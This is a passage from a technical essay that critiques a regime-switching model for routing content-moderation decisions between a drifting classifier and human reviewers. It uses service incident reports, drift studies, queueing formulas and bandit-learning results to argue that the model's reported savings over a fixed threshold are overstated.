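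The patterns of error over time that Vela and colleagues found are more useful than the percentage. Some errors grew slowly, while others rose sharply after a year of good performance, even though the data showed no break. Errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waits rose and fell in a yearly cycle. A platform could predict this recurring drift far better than a random switch because it follows the calendar.

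They also describe errors that cluster around a few likely values, and they warn that a model may switch erratically between such states. However, each point in those clusters comes from a separate simulated deployment with its own training date. Their plots of a model moving between clusters over time show the importance of its input features after repeated retraining. Neither result directly supports regimes, because a regime model describes the error rate of one unchanged model over time.

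### Faults in live services

Incident reports from live services often describe sudden drops in reliability followed by full recovery. In the Cloudflare case, the network failed, recovered and failed again because the system rebuilt its feature file every five minutes, and the file was bad only if the query ran on a part of the database that already had the new permissions. The chance of a bad file grew as engineers updated more of the database, until every file was bad. The outage ended after about three hours, when they restored an old copy of the file.

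Some email filter failures have lasted longer. According to Microsoft's *EX1227432* (2026), its Exchange Online service quarantined legitimate messages as phishing from 5 to 12 February 2026 after an update to a rule about web links. That failure came from a rule and not a learned classifier, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* lists several earlier incidents in the same service, including one in May 2025 in which a machine learning model flagged Gmail messages as spam. IBTimes UK's *What Is Phishing?* reports another in 2024 that lasted over two weeks. A filter that repeatedly fails and recovers is close to what Wang and Rachev have in mind, although each of these failures had its own cause.

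Classifiers built on language models inherit the faults of the service that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping bugs in its Claude models in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August. A routine change on 29 August misrouted more traffic, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour. If misrouted requests failed twice as often as others, the average error rate would have risen by 0.8% at first and by 16% at the peak. A single bug produced at least two levels of reliability before it was repaired. Some users were affected much more than others, because the system tended to send their follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

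Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, records further dates from Anthropic's status page. In spring 2026, three changes caused another run of problems at Anthropic, this time in its programming tool Claude Code. LeadDev gives the dates when the changes began, and the blog gu-log (2026) quotes Anthropic's repair dates for two of them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), the changes did not affect the underlying model or the interface that other companies' software calls. A moderation classifier using that interface would therefore not have been affected.

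| Episode | Length |
|---|---|
| Cloudflare bot scores, 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, serving bugs, 2025 | 56.5 hours |
| Claude Code, limit on answer length, 2026 | 4 days |
| Exchange Online, link rule, 2026 | 7.5 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, corrupted output, 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Haiku 3.5, faulty word selection, 2025 | 10 days |
| Exchange Online, phishing filter, 2024 | over 2 weeks |
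| Claude Code, lost reasoning history, 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, misrouted requests, 2025 | 30 days |
| Claude Code, reduced reasoning effort, 2026 | 34 days |

The list probably leaves out many mild episodes, since it includes only those that someone noticed, repaired and wrote up. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the 2025 degradation, and the company opened its investigation because users kept complaining. The length of each episode also reflects how quickly engineers responded, so a company with better monitoring would have had shorter episodes. People ended these drift periods, whereas a regime model usually treats the end of a drift period as a random event.

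### When the provider changes the model

A company that rents a language model may not know that the model has changed. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes version drift, in which the provider delivers the same model differently, from product drift, in which the provider replaces or removes the model. The provider could reverse the 2025 Claude bugs, which were version drift, but product drift is often permanent.

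Evidence of unannounced changes is suggestive but thin. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to evaluate other AI systems. A measure of the evaluator's influence averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI updated the model without announcing it. The researchers checked that the test procedure and model name were the same, but an exact zero in every run could also come from a fault between their code and the model.

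A classifier's average accuracy can also stay the same while the cases it gets wrong change. *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment* (2026) retested AI tools on classifying twelve mathematics tasks. Google's Gemini got seven right both before and after a model update, but not the same seven. Another tool, Coteach, fell from nine right to six. With only twelve tasks, either result could easily be due to chance.

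*Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography* retested three language models on fracture detection after a month. Changes in accuracy ranged from −5.2 to +8.6 percentage points, and none was statistically significant. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched from right to wrong on 13 cases and from wrong to right on 19. Language models can answer differently when asked the same question twice, so some of those switches would probably have appeared even in an immediate retest.

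Announced updates are easier to study, and they can move reliability in either direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays, scoring their agreement with human graders on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose by between 0.025 and 0.059 (a 90% interval) from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by between 0.090 and 0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6. A model in Amazon's Nova family improved by between 0.122 and 0.172, and the result for Meta's Llama was inconclusive. These changes are sudden, as in a regime model, but the Sonnet grader's agreement ended about 0.07 below where it started, so a regime model with one stable and one drift regime would have needed a third.

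## How is a changing cost of automation written as a regime-switching process?

Wang and Rachev make the cost of automation depend on the current regime, *θ* (theta), so *c*(*s*) becomes *c*(*s*, *θ*). The regime jumps at random between a few values, which makes the cost a regime-switching process.

### Posts, scores and regimes

Posts arrive as a Poisson process, so an arrival is equally likely in every short interval of the same length, regardless of earlier arrivals. In the example, ten posts arrive per minute on average, with a mean gap of six seconds. Each post has a risk score drawn independently from one fixed distribution, which in the example is Beta(2, 5), with density 30*s*(1 − *s*)⁴. The mean score is about 0.29, and the share of posts scoring above *s* is (1 − *s*)⁵(1 + 5*s*).

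The regime follows a continuous-time Markov chain, which stays in one state for a random time and then jumps to another. The chance of a jump in the next instant depends only on the current state. In the example, the classifier switches from a stable regime to a drift regime at a rate of 0.05 per minute, and back at a rate of 0.2 per minute. In any given second, a stable classifier has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of starting to drift, and a drifting one has about a 1 in 300 chance of recovering.

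If the chain leaves a regime at rate *r*, the probability that it is still there after *t* minutes is e^(−*rt*). Summing that probability over all *t* gives the mean duration:

∫₀^∞ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 1/*r*.

Stable periods therefore last 20 minutes on average, and drift periods five. Over a long stretch the chain must enter drift as often as it leaves, so if *p* is the share of time in drift,

0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.2.

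Automating a post with score *s* costs 50*s*² in the stable regime and 100*s*² in the drift regime. The classifier spends 80% of the time in the stable regime and 20% in drift, so the average cost over time is 0.8 × 50*s*² + 0.2 × 100*s*² = 60*s*².

| | Stable | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of leaving, per minute | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Mean duration | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Share of time | 80% | 20% |
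| Cost of automating a post with score *s* | 50*s*² | 100*s*² |
| Mean cost per post if the platform automates everything | 5.36 | 10.71 |
| Escalation threshold if only the review fee of 2 matters | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The 60*s*² average is right for someone who doesn't know the current regime, but for someone who does, it becomes right only gradually. If the classifier is drifting now, the probability that it will be drifting *t* minutes later is 0.2 + 0.8e^(−0.25*t*). If it is stable now, that probability is 0.2 − 0.2e^(−0.25*t*). After five minutes, these probabilities are 43% and 14%. After twenty minutes, both are within a percentage point of 20%.

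The cost curve makes more sense if we assume that every error costs 50 and that the error probability is *s*² when the classifier is stable and 2*s*² in drift, rather than *s* and 2*s*. The probability in drift then exceeds 1 for only about 1% of posts, whereas 2*s* would exceed 1 for the 11% of posts that score above 0.5. Under this assumption, the score ranks posts by risk but is not itself a probability, and the classifier gets about 11% of posts wrong when stable and 21% in drift.

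### Minutes or days?

Multiplying both switching rates by the same number leaves the 80/20 split and the 60*s*² average unchanged. A platform therefore has the same average cost whether its classifier drifts for five days in every 25 days or five minutes in every 25 minutes, although its reviewers face a very different problem in each case.

Wang and Rachev write that deploying a repaired model takes hours to weeks once someone has detected drift, yet their simulated classifier recovers in five minutes on average. At their rates, about 58 drift periods begin every day, and one lasting at least an hour would occur about once in eight years. The shortest of the real incidents listed earlier, Cloudflare's, lasted three hours. Their example shows how the mechanism works, but I wouldn't treat its parameters as typical of a deployed system.

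But even this chain is slow compared with the work in the queue, where a review takes 50 seconds. Budhiraja, Ghosh and Liu (2019), in *Dynamic Scheduling for Markov Modulated Single-server Multiclass Queueing Systems in Heavy Traffic*, treat fast and slow environments separately. They study how a server should choose which class of job to work on next, and find that a rule based on long-run average service rates is close to optimal at every speed they analyse. However, they let service rates vary only when the environment changes fast, and leave open the cases where rates vary in a slower environment. Their rule also applies to ordering jobs already in the queue, so long-run averages may not be good enough for deciding which jobs enter it.

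### What drift may do to the cost curve

Wang and Rachev make three assumptions about the cost. Within any regime, it rises with the score, at a rate that never slows. A more severe regime never lowers the cost at any score. And drift adds at least as much cost at high scores as at low ones, so that for any *s*′ > *s*,

*c*(*s*′, drift) − *c*(*s*′, stable) ≥ *c*(*s*, drift) − *c*(*s*, stable).

They call this last property supermodularity. The example has it because drift adds 50*s*², which rises from 0.5 at a score of 0.1 to 8 at a score of 0.4.

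A single escalation threshold is optimal because the cost rises with the score, so if one post is worth reviewing, every post with a higher score is too. None of the paper's proofs uses supermodularity, but its practical advice depends on something like it. Lowering the threshold during drift sends people the posts just below the old threshold, which helps only if drift has made those posts more dangerous. Wang and Rachev say, without citing evidence, that edge cases (posts with high scores) are the first to fail when conditions shift.

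Fraud is a counterexample. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that skilled attackers can craft transactions that receive legitimate-looking scores while the real boundary between fraud and honest business moves. Suppose that during drift 2% of posts belong to a new scam, that the classifier approves all of them with scores below 0.1, that each one costs 50, and that nothing else changes. Scams then make up 15% of the posts scoring below 0.1, and automating a post in that group costs 7.8 on average, as much as automating an ordinary post with a score of 0.39.

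The cost no longer rises with the score, so no single threshold is right. If only the fee mattered, the platform should review posts below 0.1 and above 0.2 and automate those in between. If it responds to a drift alarm by lowering the threshold from 0.2 to 0.14, reviewers get about 1.4 extra posts a minute. They find no scams among them, and each would have cost less than the fee to automate. The scam still costs 10 a minute. A single threshold low enough to catch every scam post would send reviewers nearly all of the ten posts that arrive each minute, and they can handle only six.

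If the scam had a tenth of the volume, the average cost below 0.1 would be about 1.1, and letting the scam through would be cheaper than reviewing the whole group.

### Evidence on confident errors

Image classifiers make errors of this kind when they are shown new varieties of a familiar category. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks to recognise broad categories from some of their subtypes and tested them on others, as if a network had learned "vehicle" from cars and aeroplanes and was then shown a ship. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 percentage points on three of the four datasets and by 7 to 13 points on the fourth, which contained plants and animals. Confidence fell by only 2 to 16 percentage points.

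For one standard network on the largest benchmark, the error rate rose from 9% on familiar images to 39% on unfamiliar ones, and the mean risk score, defined as one minus confidence, rose from 0.07 to 0.18. On the three higher-resolution benchmarks with large accuracy losses, a threshold that escalated 5% of the familiar images would have escalated 12% to 16% of the unfamiliar ones, although the network got 39% to 55% of the unfamiliar images wrong.

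In the tests by Su and colleagues, the scores also became worse at ranking errors above correct decisions. AUROC, which measures this ranking, fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on the datasets with large accuracy losses. In Wang and Rachev's example, AUROC rises during drift, from about 0.79 to 0.83, because doubling every error probability removes more correct decisions from the high scores than from the low ones. The drop in the tests doesn't refute supermodularity, since adding the same error probability at every score could also worsen the ranking, but it suggests that doubling the cost curve is an optimistic model of drift.

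How much a classifier's confidence falls depends on the kind of shift. Su and colleagues blurred or otherwise corrupted familiar images until accuracy had fallen by as much as it did on new subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images, against 9.9 on the new subtypes. So a risk score may respond reasonably well to a dirty camera and poorly to a new product. Even when images are visibly damaged, though, confidence may not fall enough to flag the errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added simulated cloud to satellite images. At the heaviest setting, accuracy averaged 15%, yet a rule that withheld low-confidence predictions still accepted nearly all predictions.

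Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, replayed 30 months of Android apps through ten malware classifiers, testing 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score. They retrained each classifier every month on 400 newly labelled apps. On average, no combination placed more than 31% of a month's errors among its 400 least confident decisions. Picking 400 apps at random would have caught about 12%, so the scores were informative, but a team reviewing those 400 least confident decisions each month would still have missed more than two thirds of the errors on average.

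Some of the scores also violated the assumption that cost rises with the score. Among the 1% of apps it was surest about, the detector with the best overall performance misclassified 13.0%, compared with 5.5% among the surest 10%. Another method misclassified 16.8% of its surest 1%, about twice the typical error rate of 8.1%. A threshold on either score would automate these decisions despite their high error rates.

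Hospital system A in Kopanitsa's study allows a more direct test of where drift adds errors. The test uses the fitted line given earlier, with predicted risk as the risk score, and covers only decisions that a patient will not deteriorate. Drift added about 3 percentage points to the error rate at a score of 0.07 but less than 1 point at 0.2, and it reduced the error rate above about 0.22. This contradicts supermodularity and the assumption that drift never lowers the cost, at least if the logistic fit describes the whole range of scores.

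Evidence from content moderation is weaker than it looks because the mix of hateful and harmless posts changed over time. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and found that most got worse at identifying hateful posts and better at identifying harmless ones. They suggest that models miss new meanings, such as "gammon" as a political insult, which would produce confident misses. But one model that apparently labelled everything harmless had an F1 score on harmless posts of 0.67 in 2017 and 0.83 in 2022, which implies that the hateful share fell from about 50% to 29%.

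This change in the mix can account for nearly all of the decline in the study's main example, mT0-large. If the model had caught the same share of hateful posts and raised false alarms at the same rate throughout, its F1 on hateful posts would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, which matches the reported decline. For GPT-4o, the same calculation predicts 0.64 in 2022, but the reported figure is 0.60, so a small real decline may remain. The study doesn't report confidence, so we can't tell whether the extra misses had low risk scores.

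I think these results together make supermodularity a poor default assumption for new kinds of fraud or abuse. It is more plausible for faults that visibly degrade the input. An organisation can check whether it holds only by reviewing some of its classifier's highest-confidence decisions.

### Drift periods with a memory

In a Markov chain, the chance of leaving a regime does not depend on how long the chain has been in it. In the example, a drift period lasts five more minutes on average, whether it began a second ago or an hour ago.

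Suppose instead that every drift period lasts exactly five minutes, because a scheduled job replaces a bad file. The mean is the same, but after four minutes only one minute remains, and only ten more posts will arrive before the period ends. A controller using the Markov chain would still plan for another five minutes and 50 posts, so it would reserve more human capacity than it needs.

Real outages seem more likely to cause the opposite mistake. In *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, an engineer's essay on service delays, Brooker (2026) says that recovery times tend to be very heavy-tailed, partly because engineers know how to fix the simple failures quickly. *measuring incidents*, a summary of several reports on software incidents, makes the more cautious claim that durations are long-tailed but follow a lognormal distribution at only some organisations.

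When the durations of drift periods have a long tail, a period that has already lasted a while will probably last much longer. If nine in ten drift periods are small faults averaging one minute and the tenth is a hard one averaging 41 minutes, the overall mean is still five minutes. But a drift period that has lasted five minutes is almost certainly a hard one, and it has about 38 minutes left on average.

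Brooker gives a formula for the mean time remaining when a customer arrives at a random moment during an outage of length *X*:

½(E[*X*] + Var(*X*)/E[*X*]).

For a mean length of five minutes, this gives a mean wait of 2.5 minutes if the length is fixed and 5 minutes if it is exponential, as in a Markov chain. In his example, half of all outages last under 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts over ten hours. The mean outage is just over an hour, but he says customers experience about six hours. That is the average full length of the outage a customer arrives during, including the part that has already passed. By his formula, the mean wait is about three hours.

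A steady decline in reliability causes a different problem. Suppose the cost rises evenly from 50*s*² to 100*s*² over 30 days, and then scheduled retraining returns it to 50*s*². A two-regime chain that spends half its time in each regime has the correct average, 75*s*². But on day 15 the true cost is 75*s*², and the chain allows only 50*s*² or 100*s*². On day 29 the controller should plan for one more day of high cost, but if drift periods in the chain last 15 days on average, it will plan for 15 more.

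More regimes can reduce both problems. Splitting drift into short and long faults with the same cost curve reproduces the long tail, and a staircase of ten regimes, each lasting three days on average, roughly approximates the decline. The staircase's total length would still vary by about nine and a half days around its mean of 30 days, and the controller would have to infer the current step.

The changing cost can also be written in other ways. If reliability declines gradually, the multiplier of *s*² can move continuously instead of jumping. Herzog and colleagues' results favour this continuous form on their main dataset, where every method's F1 fell by 0.8 to 1.6 points a month despite retraining, though the decline was mild or absent on three older datasets. A semi-Markov process keeps the regimes but lets the chance of leaving one depend on how long it has lasted. In a self-exciting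 process, each error makes further errors more likely for a while.

A Markov chain is preferable mostly for computational reasons. Kumar, Lewis and Topaloglu (2018) explain in *Dynamic Service Rate Control for a Single Server Queue* that when arrival rates follow a fixed pattern in time, the controller must track time as well as the queue, so there is a continuum of states instead of a countable list. They tried approximating a periodic pattern with a Markov chain and found the early results encouraging.

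### Known regimes, constant traffic

Wang and Rachev also assume that the controller knows every regime in advance, including its cost curve and switching rates, and can see which one is current. New kinds of fraud make even the list of regimes doubtful, since a bank can't list a regime or know its cost curve before it discovers the fraud. In *FRAUDGUESS*, for example, Cordeiro, Lee and Faloutsos (2025) report that their system discovered three new behaviours in a real financial dataset.

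Even known regimes may not fit the model, because it requires them to have the same order from mild to severe at every score. Automation costs more under the scam described above than under the example's ordinary drift when scores are low, but less when scores are high, so these two regimes can't be ordered that way.

Arrivals and scores have the same distribution in both regimes, so spending 20% of the time in drift also means that 20% of posts arrive during drift. If a spam attack both raised the classifier's error rate and doubled arrivals to 20 a minute, a third of all posts would arrive during drift, and the average cost per post would be about 67*s*² instead of 60*s*². Adding this to the model is not hard in principle, since Kumar and colleagues already let the arrival rate follow a Markov chain, but the team's workload and the classifier's error rate would then tend to rise together.

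The scores also change. In the tests by Su and colleagues, they rose on unfamiliar images, though by too little, so a fixed threshold would have sent somewhat more work to people. Herzog and colleagues reset their thresholds every month using the previous six months of scores, aiming to refer about 12% of apps. The actual share averaged between 9% and 24%, depending on the method.

The assumption that risk scores have the same distribution in both regimes also fits poorly with Wang and Rachev's advice to lower thresholds when a statistical test signals drift. The tests they name compare recent data with older data, so they would not detect the drift if applied to the scores. They could still work on the raw inputs, but only for drift that changes the inputs without changing the distribution of scores.

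## What goes wrong when the rule assumes a constant cost?

A platform that tracks its classifier's errors for long enough can estimate the average cost of automation, which is 60*s*² for a post with risk score *s* in Wang and Rachev's example. A threshold based on that average sends too many posts to people while the classifier is stable and too few while it is drifting. This does little damage if drift doubles the cost of automation, but a lot if drift raises it tenfold.

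### One threshold for two regimes

The full price of a review is the fee plus the shadow price of capacity, which rises and falls with the queue. Holding the full price at 8 isolates the effect of drift. The platform should escalate a post if automating it would cost at least 8. The stable cost curve, 50*s*², reaches 8 at a score of 0.40, and the drift curve, 100*s*², reaches it at 0.28. The average curve reaches it at 0.37, which is too low a threshold for the stable regime and too high for the drift regime.

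With the threshold at 0.37, reviewers check an extra 6% of posts during stable periods, those scoring between 0.37 and 0.40. Each of these reviews costs 8 and prevents an expected loss of between 6.7 and 8. During drift, the classifier decides 17% of all posts when they should have gone to a person, at an expected loss of between 8 and 13.3 each. When a review costs 8, a platform can improve on this threshold only by finding out which regime it is in, because its true expected loss is otherwise 60*s*².

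### How much a wrong threshold costs

Suppose the cost curve is *ks*², the right threshold is *T*, and the platform uses one that is off by a small amount *d*. If *f* is the density of risk scores, a share *f*(*T*)·*d* of all tasks falls between the two thresholds and takes the wrong route. A task scoring exactly *T* loses nothing, because both routes cost the same there. The slope of *ks*² at *T* is 2*kT*, so the loss rises to about 2*kTd* at the wrong threshold and averages *kTd*. Multiplying this average by the share of tasks gives

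loss per task ≈ *k* · *T* · *f*(*T*) · *d*².

Doubling the threshold error quadruples the loss, because twice as many tasks take the wrong route and each loses twice as much on average.

In the example, the threshold is off by 0.035 in the stable regime and by 0.082 in drift. The formula gives a loss of 0.038 per post in the stable regime and 0.43 in drift, while exact integration gives 0.040 and 0.41. Weighted by the time spent in each regime, the loss averages 0.11 per post, or 1.1 a minute. With the right threshold in each regime, the cost would be 4.32 per post, so ignoring the regime adds only 2.6%. About 72% of that loss occurs during drift, which takes up 20% of the time.

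If drift raises the cost tenfold, to 500*s*², the average curve becomes 140*s*² and puts the threshold at 0.24. The right thresholds are 0.40 in stable periods and 0.13 in drift. Using 0.24 throughout loses 0.97 per post in stable periods and 2.5 in drift. The formula underestimates these losses, at 0.81 and 1.8, because the threshold errors are too large for it to be accurate.

Many organisations would do worse than this, because they calibrate a classifier once, before deployment, and keep the stable threshold of 0.40 throughout. The last row of the table shows the result, assuming that an error costs 50 and that during tenfold drift the classifier misclassifies every post scoring above 0.32.

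| Full price of review held at 8 | Drift doubles the cost | Drift raises the cost tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Right thresholds, stable and drift | 0.40 and 0.28 | 0.40 and 0.13 |
| Threshold from the average cost | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Cost per post with the right thresholds | 4.32 | 4.69 |
| Extra cost with the average threshold | 0.11 (2.6%) | 1.28 (27%) |
| Extra cost with the stable threshold throughout | 0.16 (3.7%) | 2.85 (61%) |

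When drift is severe, the average threshold adds cost even while the classifier is reliable. In the tenfold case, about 60% of the extra cost arises in stable periods, when people review posts that the classifier could have handled safely.

The tenfold column probably overstates what a platform could save by knowing the regime. At a threshold of 0.13, about 83% of posts would go to the team, or 8.3 a minute, but the team can handle only six. The queue would grow throughout the drift period, so the full cost of a review would rise above 8.

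Measured drift often looks more like the twofold case. In Kopanitsa's hospital data, the error rate on the lowest-risk decisions roughly doubled over many months. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models under drift, found that an unchanged model lost less than 2 points or improved in five transitions between periods. The best response also depended on the size of the change. The audit's adaptive loop had the lowest cost of nine approaches in nine of ten transitions. The exception was the largest drop, from 2013 to 2014, when choosing a new threshold for each window of data had a cost of 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the loop. Broken data feeds can be far worse than any of these changes. When Cloudflare's older software gave all traffic the same bot score, the scores carried no information.

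### The simulated comparison

Wang and Rachev simulated 10,000 minutes of their moderation system under three policies. The static policy keeps one threshold. The drift-blind policy adjusts the threshold to queue length but assumes average reliability. The optimal policy adjusts it to both queue length and the regime.

| Policy | Cost per minute | Severe errors | Mean queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 58.37 | 40.85% | 0.22 |
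| Drift-blind | 27.00 | 4.65% | 5.78 |
| Optimal | 26.05 | 2.54% | 6.14 |

In the paper's main result, the optimal policy costs 55.4% less than the static one. The drift-blind policy already achieves 97% of that saving. Knowing the regime cuts the remaining cost by only about 3.5%, but it cuts the severe error rate by 45%.

These two results can both be true because, near the best threshold, a review costs about as much as the errors it prevents. A platform can therefore change its error rate a good deal without changing its total cost much. The earlier example with a full price of 8 shows this, again assuming that every error costs 50. Replacing the average threshold with the right one for each regime halves the errors during drift, from 7.0% of posts to 3.5%. But in stable periods the platform reviews fewer posts, and errors rise from 3.5% to 4.3%. The overall error rate stays at 4.2%,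 and nearly all the saving comes from reviewing 27.8% of posts instead of 29.1%.

A large fall in severe errors may therefore mean that the platform makes fewer errors in total, or only that fewer of them occur during drift. Wang and Rachev don't define a severe error where they report the rate, so it isn't possible to tell from their figures which happened.

### Checking the static baseline

The 55.4% saving depends on the static policy's cost of 58.37, and that policy sent only about 2.6% of posts to human reviewers. Its mean queue, which includes posts under review, was 0.22. Since a review takes 50 seconds, about 0.26 posts a minute reached the five reviewers, who were idle about 96% of the time. In the assumed distribution, 2.6% of posts score above roughly 0.64. A fixed threshold at that score should cost about 57.3 a minute, close to the reported 58.37, so the static policy very probably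 used a threshold near 0.64.

This doesn't fit Wang and Rachev's account of the static policy. They write that they chose its threshold by a grid search to minimise total cost, but other fixed thresholds had a much lower total cost. They also blame its poor performance partly on "massive queues" during bursts of arrivals, but the team was almost always idle and had no such queues.

The cost of a fixed threshold is easy to calculate. The posts that reach the team still arrive as a Poisson process, and the regime doesn't affect the queue, so the average cost curve of 60*s*² gives the exact long-run error cost. The remaining step is to find the mean queue length, using the Erlang C formula from queueing theory. It gives the probability *C* that an arriving task finds every server busy. Let *m* be the number of servers, *a* the arrival rate divided by the rate at which one server works, and *ρ*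 = *a*/*m* the share of time that each server is busy. Then

*C* = *A* / (*A* + Σ *aᵏ*/*k*!), where *A* = *aᵐ* / (*m*!(1 − *ρ*)) and the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *m* − 1.

The mean number of tasks waiting or under review is *a* + *Cρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

At a threshold of 0.30, about 42% of posts reach the team, or 4.2 a minute. With five reviewers each handling 1.2 posts a minute, *a* is 3.5, *ρ* is 0.70 and *C* is 0.38, so the mean queue is 4.4 posts. The table totals the costs per minute, with a fee of 2 per review and a delay cost of 0.5 per minute for each queued post.

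| Fixed threshold | Mean queue | Errors | Fees | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0.2 | 56.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 57.3 |
| 0.30 | 4.4 | 12.5 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 23.1 |
| 0.27 | 6.6 | 9.2 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 22.2 |

A fixed threshold of 0.30 therefore costs about 23 a minute, less than the 26.05 that Wang and Rachev report for their optimal policy. The best fixed threshold, about 0.27, costs about 22.2. An optimal policy can't cost more than a fixed threshold, because keeping the threshold fixed is one of its options. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since over 10,000 minutes it should move the average cost by only a few tenths. Either the simulated policy was not optimal, or the simulated system differed from the one in the paper.

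The misprinted capacity does not explain the discrepancy, because these calculations use the correct figure of 6.0 posts a minute. If the team could review the printed 7.5 posts a minute, the cost at the threshold of 0.27 would be only about 20.9, and the discrepancy would be larger.

The headline saving therefore disappears when the baseline is a well-chosen fixed threshold. The reported optimal policy costs about 17% more than the best fixed threshold. A truly optimal policy would cost less than both, but probably not much less than the best fixed threshold. The best drift-blind policy, found by solving the model, costs about 21.7 a minute, roughly 2% less than that threshold.

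Knowing the regime as well might save another 0.5 a minute. This estimate repeats the earlier loss calculation with a full price of 4 instead of 8. A price of 4 is more typical of this system, since 60*s*² is about 4.4 at the best fixed threshold. The estimate ignores the extra queueing during drift, so the true saving may be smaller. Altogether, the optimal policy should cost about 5% less than the best fixed threshold with these parameters.

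The static policy's poor result suggests a different practical lesson from the paper's. Moving a fixed threshold from 0.64 to 0.27 cuts the cost by about 61%, without the platform having to monitor the queue or the classifier. An organisation that has never checked its threshold against its costs should probably start by doing that. Tracking the regime is worth more when drift is severe or when errors during drift are especially harmful.

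### Why learning doesn't fix it

A platform that doesn't know its cost of automation can try to learn it from experience. But many methods that combine learning with a human queue assume the cost is constant.

In *Learning When to Automate*, Montanari, Scarsini and Perchet (2026) study a service in which every task goes first to a chatbot. A controller decides how much to spend on the chatbot's attempt, and the tasks it fails to resolve join a human queue for their type. With full spending, the chatbot resolves a task of type *k* with probability *pₖ*, which the controller doesn't know at the start. The controller estimates *pₖ* as the share of successes in all past attempts and adds a margin for uncertainty. It then runs the chatbot whenever the expected relief to the queue justifies the expense.

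Montanari and colleagues measure this policy by its regret, which is its expected extra cost over the best policy that knows all the probabilities in advance. They prove that, with *K* types and *T* tasks, regret grows no faster than a constant times *K*√(*T* log *T*), provided the system has some spare capacity. Regret per task therefore shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. They also prove that the queues are mean-rate stable, meaning the ratio of expected backlog to elapsed time goes to zero.

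Both guarantees require every *pₖ* to stay fixed. The proof treats the chatbot's results on each type as independent draws with the same success probability, so with enough attempts the estimate is very likely to be within the margin of the true value. The simulations cover strong, medium and weak chatbots, but no chatbot changes strength during a run.

If the chatbot does change, the estimate adjusts slowly. Suppose the chatbot resolves 90% of 5,000 tasks of one type, and then a fault reduces its success rate to 60%. After another 500 attempts, the average over the whole history is still 87%. In a run of 30,000 tasks of five types, the controller would add a margin of about 5.5 percentage points at that point and plan as if the chatbot succeeded 93% of the time. The average would take 5,000 attempts at the new rate to fall to 75%.

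If the chatbot kept switching between the two rates, the estimate would settle near their long-run average. More data would only reduce the estimated uncertainty around a number that, like the threshold of 0.37, is wrong in both regimes.

Learning can correct a classifier whose scores are wrong in a constant way. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that answers queries with a confidence level, and a queue of experts who check some of the answers. The model's accuracy at each confidence level is unknown but fixed. On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, one model's confidence poorly predicted whether it was right. A rule that treated the confidence scores as the model's actual accuracy had a regret of 2,579 over 100,000 queries, compared with 100 for the paper's learning algorithm, KL-PBD.

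The system gets feedback on an answer only if an expert checks it. After a few lucky answers, a learner that uses the plain average of past results can overestimate the model's accuracy at some confidence level. It then stops escalating those queries, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. On the medical questions, this learner's regret was 234 over 10,000 queries and 4,718 over 200,000, roughly proportional to the number of queries. KL-PBD instead uses a pessimistic estimate of accuracy and keeps escalating until enough checked answers show that the model is reliable. Its regret rose only from 52 to 115 over the same range.

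Drift could later cause the same problem for KL-PBD. Its estimate for a confidence level changes only when an expert checks another answer at that level. Once the pessimistic estimate is high enough, the system may accept every answer at that level, even when the experts are idle. If the model then became less accurate at that level, the estimate would not fall, because experts would no longer be checking those answers.

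The problem is more general than these two algorithms. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, studied a gambler who repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. If the payouts are fixed, a good strategy tries each inferior machine only about log *T* times in *T* rounds. It must therefore go through long stretches of hardly trying one of them, and that machine could become the best without the gambler noticing. They prove that any strategy with regret of order log *T* under fixed payouts can suffer regret of at least order *T*/log *T* when payouts change.

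One of their simulations shows this with three machines. The first pays out half the time throughout. The third pays out 40% of the time, rises to 90% at round 3,000, and returns to 40% at round 5,000. UCB-1, a standard strategy for fixed payouts, found the improvement quickly because it had rarely played the third machine and its estimate of that machine's payout was still uncertain. After the second change, it took a very long time to return to the first machine because it had by then collected many good results from the third.

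Giving old results less weight, or using only recent ones, helps when the cost changes. Garivier and Moulines analyse both strategies. If the number of changes stays limited as *T* grows, regret under either strategy grows roughly as √*T*. If changes keep coming at a steady rate, the upper bounds on regret grow in proportion to *T*.

In Wang and Rachev's example, the classifier keeps switching regimes, about once every 125 posts. After each switch, the learner loses a little until it has seen enough new results to adjust, so its average loss never shrinks to zero. A shorter window reduces the delay in adjusting but makes every estimate noisier.

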